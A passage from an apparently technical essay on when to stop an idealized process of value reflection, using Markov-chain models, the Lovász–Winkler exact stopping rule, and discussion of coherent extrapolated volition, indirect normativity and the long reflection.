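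The last remedy is to constrain the process, for example by forbidding the AI to coerce anyone or by allowing it only relaxed conversation. Armstrong is doubtful. Anyone who could define "coercion" precisely would already be closer to solving the original problem. And although we can't easily change a friend's core values by talking to them, a much more capable AI might be able to.

### Objections to the argument

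One commenter on the essay replied that values can end up arbitrarily far from where they started without being arbitrarily bad. He cares about nature, literature and democracy, but he would accept descendants who had replaced these things with something incomprehensible, as long as they were happy and suffered little. Armstrong answered that the commenter then values these things only for himself, so descendants without them are not far from his present values.

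This made the argument depend on how one measures distance. A reply in the same discussion suggests a measure for agents that each maximize a utility function, which is a numerical score for outcomes. The distance from U to V is how much U loses if an agent maximizing V takes over:

d(U, V) = E_U(U) − E_V(U),

where E_V(U) is the expected score on U when the agent maximizes V. Suppose U counts only happiness, while V counts happiness and poetry equally. An agent maximizing V might still achieve 90% of the possible happiness, so U loses little. An agent maximizing U might produce no poetry at all, and V could lose half of what it measures. The distance therefore differs with the direction. It also depends on what the world makes cheap. Another commenter pointed out that a value system might recommend filling the universe with simple pleasures only because they cost a millionth as much as richer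 lives, in which case it could still be close to ours.

A different objection is that the lotus-eaters' world is bad for reasons other than its stability. A future that alternated between lotus-eaters and outsourcers would be about as bad as either, and it would never meet the stopping criterion. This seems right, but the criterion still doesn't distinguish a good final state from a bad one.

The same commenter asked why Armstrong extends his worry to moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of us. Many people would like to end up with the moral truth, however far away it is. Armstrong replied that we should already be able to recognize a good destination as at least tolerable. Tying the process to our current values should change little if the destination is good, and will help if it isn't.

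However, tying reflection to current values does the most harm where those values are most mistaken. Abolition would have been far from the values of someone brought up to defend slavery, so a penalty on distance would have kept her near the view she needed to abandon. Some realists expect the moral truth to horrify us at first, and for them this is a real drawback. Whether to accept it depends on whether drift or a bad starting point is the greater danger.

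### Fixed and random horizons

A fixed horizon is the simplest rule. Anyone can check that the designer followed it, and nothing that happens in the run can affect when it ends. But the horizon's length is arbitrary, and if the process cycles, the result depends on which phase it is in when it stops. A participant who knows the deadline can also save her best argument until nobody has time to answer it.

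Stopping with the same small probability after every step avoids the last two problems. Nobody can plan for the end, and over many runs a cycle gets averaged out. In the four-position example, stopping competes with the fresh draws from π that arrive every 800 steps on average, and the starting point matters only if the stop comes first. If M is the mean number of steps, a run that starts in A ends there with probability

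0.2 + 0.8/(1 + M/800).

| Horizon, or mean horizon | Chance of ending in A, fixed horizon | Chance of ending in A, random horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 steps | 0.20 | 0.26 |

The starting point keeps more influence under the random horizon because some runs end very early. With a mean of 1,000 steps, a tenth of runs stop within about 105 steps. The designer still has to choose the mean, however. Liberty overtakes welfare at a mean of 1,333 steps instead of at step 785, so a designer who wanted welfare to win could choose a mean of 1,200.

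### Stopping when nothing changes

Many people would stop a deliberation once it had settled. One such rule is to stop when the reflector has stayed in the same pair for a set number of steps.

| Steps without a crossing | Ends in A, from a start in A | Ends in A, from a start in B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 43% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 10% | 5% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 2% |

With a short wait, the result is almost always the starting pair. A longer wait reduces the influence of the start, but the results don't approach π, which gives A 20%. Stays average 1,000 steps in A and 4,000 in B, so hardly any stay in A lasts long enough to pass a demanding test. A long wait therefore selects B well above its long-run share.

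Letting the reflector judge when to stop adds another bias, as with the language models that declared convergence after a single revision. In a related essay, *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, Armstrong notes that when a morality is judged finished by its own standards, mistakes tend to end the process too soon. His example is someone trying to reconcile the preservation of cultures with individual freedom. If she drops either value at any point, she can reach a consistent position much more easily, but the dropped value is unlikely to return.

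A commenter on that essay proposed stopping when the expected improvement from another round of reflection is too small to justify the time and effort, and starting again if circumstances change. People usually decide when to stop thinking this way, but the rule works badly in a metastable set. If the exit probability is known and constant, quiet steps don't make a crossing any more or less likely, so unless something else changes, someone following the rule either stops immediately or continues until she crosses. If the exit probability is unknown, each quiet step lowers her estimate of it, and she eventually stops in the set where she has been stuck.

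### A rule that stops exactly at π

Lovász and Winkler (1995), in *Exact Mixing in an Unknown Markov Chain*, found a rule whose final state has exactly the distribution π, although the person applying it knows neither π nor the transition rule. For two groups such as A and B, it works like this:

1. Toss a fair coin to choose A or B, and wait until the reflector is there.
2. Let her take one more step. If she moves to the other group, stop there. If not, toss again.
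3. After six failures, replace the single step with one or two steps, chosen at random. After six more, use one to four steps, and keep doubling the maximum in this way.

If the coin picks A, the attempt ends in B with probability 0.001, and if it picks B, the attempt ends in A with probability 0.00025. Runs therefore stop in B four times as often as in A, which matches the ratio in π. The longer moves in step 3 keep this ratio and make success more likely.

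For more than two positions, the rule is to pick one as a target, wait for the reflector to visit each of the others, and record where she is a random number of steps after each visit. Each record gives an arrow from the visited position to the recorded one. If following the arrows leads to the target from every position, the reflection stops when she reaches the target. Otherwise the procedure starts again. This works because a position's long-run share is proportional to the total probability of all the arrow patterns that lead to it. With two groups, the only pattern leading to B is an arrow from A to B.

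The rule is slow. In the four-position example, the two-group version takes about 64,000 steps on average from a start in A, nearly all of them spent waiting for the reflector to return to the group selected by the coin toss. Someone who knew the transition rule could stop after 3,000 steps and be within 0.02 of π. For n positions, Lovász and Winkler prove that the average is less than 6n²h² steps, where h is the largest mean hitting time, the average number of steps from one position to another for the slowest pair. Here h is about 4,000 steps, so the bound is about 1.5 billion steps.

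They also prove that no such rule can stop before the reflector has visited every position. Suppose a rule sometimes stopped before she had reached some position C. If C became a million times harder to leave, runs that hadn't reached it would be unaffected, so the rule would still stop those runs outside C. But almost all of π would now be on C, so the stopping position would no longer follow π. With 50 yes-or-no judgments, she would have to visit all of the roughly 10¹⁵ combinations. The rule must also be given the number of positions, so it can't detect one missing from the list.

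So the rule doesn't help when mixing is slow because crossings are rare, but it does help with another kind of slow mixing. Suppose a reflector goes round 20 positions in a fixed order, except that at one of them she pauses for a step once in a million visits. Her position stays predictable for millions of steps, yet she can get from any position to any other within about 20. Lovász and Winkler show that if we draw the horizon uniformly from 1 to t, the probability of stopping at each position is at least 1 − h/t of its long-run value, where h is the longest expected time to get from one position to another. With t = 200, that is about 90%, even though mixing takes millions of steps.

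A simulation can use a shortcut when there are only two metastable sets. One copy starts in A and another in B, and both stop after the first crossing, once the copy that crossed has settled, so they end in the same set. The crossing goes from A to B with probability 0.001/0.00125 = 0.8, which is B's share of π, and it comes after 800 steps on average. With three or more sets, waiting until all the copies are in the same set generally gives a distribution other than π.

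### Adding randomness

If crossings are rare, a designer can speed them up by making the reflector less predictable, for example by raising a language model's temperature. This usually changes the answer too.

Suppose that at each step of the four-position example, the experimenter has a 0.02 probability of moving the reflector to a pair chosen by a coin toss. The relaxation time falls from 800 steps to 47. But the long-run share of A rises from 20% to 48%, because the coin tosses now cause nearly all the crossings and are equally likely to pick either pair. The run converges quickly to a distribution that depends more on the coin than on her own reflection.

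In the model of mutually supporting judgments, lowering the coupling β adds randomness. Reducing it from 1.5 to 1.1 almost removes the barrier for 50 judgments. But it also loosens each coherent system, so that about 75% of the reflector's judgments agree with it instead of 93%. If the designer then restored the original coupling, the reflector would settle into one system or the other. The outcome would depend on which system is easier to enter from a confused state, as it did for the undecided reflector whose two convictions differed in durability.

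Random jumps leave π unchanged if the experimenter accepts each one with the right probability. A jump from B to A would need to succeed one-quarter as often as a jump from A to B. To set that ratio, the experimenter must already know how common A and B are in the long run, which the experiment was meant to measure.

Extra randomness also speeds up entry into positions that end reflection. If the chance of adopting a creed that forbids doubt rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 per step, the average time before adopting it falls from 10,000 steps to 1,000.

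### How actual proposals end

Coherent extrapolated volition does not specify how long the extrapolation should run. The AI in Yudkowsky's proposal would repeatedly predict humanity's idealized wishes and look for the ones that converge. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* lets the idealized people consider all the arguments, which describes an end point but not the number of steps to it. A real computation would need a way to test whether it had reached that point.

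The proposal's requirement that people's extrapolated wishes agree doesn't by itself protect against stopping early. If everyone started in A and followed the transition rule of the four-position example, 91% would put welfare first after 100 steps, and the AI would find broad agreement on a view that only 20% would hold in the long run. If half of humanity started in each pair, 46% would put welfare first after 100 steps, and the AI would correctly find no agreement. The requirement works better when the people it covers start from very different positions.

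Paul Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) proposes a goal for an AI that lets a simulated person decide when to stop deliberating. The goal is whatever a human in a simulated environment, with powerful computers and a very long time to think, eventually settles on. The AI would not need to run the simulation, only to reason about its likely result. Christiano offered this as a precisely specified goal that was "not terrible", although he didn't consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI. The simulated person might deliberate for a million years, but she might also be satisfied too soon, which is the same weakness as in stopping when a person declares her views stable. Christiano later worried that such hypothetical people would be very unlike real ones and might reach different conclusions. In a newer version, people in the real world pass the decision to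 their own future selves in a series of steps.

The long reflection, which Toby Ord discusses in *The Precipice* (2020) and William MacAskill in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), would be a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what kind of future to aim for. Neither gives it a fixed length. Ord doesn't think humanity must finish reflecting before it acts, but he wants it to be confident of the broad direction before taking any step it might be unable to undo. MacAskill doubts that anything like the full version will happen and treats it as an ideal to approximate.

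Ord's condition has an advantage over the other rules because it lets the amount of reflection depend on what is at stake. A society could act after a short deliberation if it can change course later, and wait longer if it can't. But confidence is a poor signal in a metastable set, where people may feel sure only because nothing has changed for generations. A society would have better grounds for confidence if groups that began with opposed values had come to agree.

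### What to report

Readers of a finite reflection need to judge how much of the result comes from the starting point and how much from the decision to stop. The table shows what to state, with the proposed experiment on 400 copies of a language model and the crossing rates of the four positions as an example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Starts | 200 copies began with welfare first and 200 with liberty first, each in several wordings |
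| Horizon | 100 revisions; one revision is one complete rewrite of the instructions |
| Stopping rule | Fixed in advance; declarations of convergence recorded but ignored |
| Runs left out | None |
| Results by start | Welfare first in 190 and 2 copies at revision 50, and in 181 and 5 at revision 100 |
| Crossings seen | 19 from welfare to liberty and 5 back, counted only after the copy had settled |
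| Sets found | Two; no copy started from or reached any other position |

Results at two horizons show whether the answer was still changing when the run ended. The entry for crossings should appear even when the number is zero, along with the total steps spent in each set, because those two figures determine the upper limit on the exit probability. If the deliberation followed one person, the entry for starts should describe her views at the start in as much detail as the entry for results describes her views at the end.
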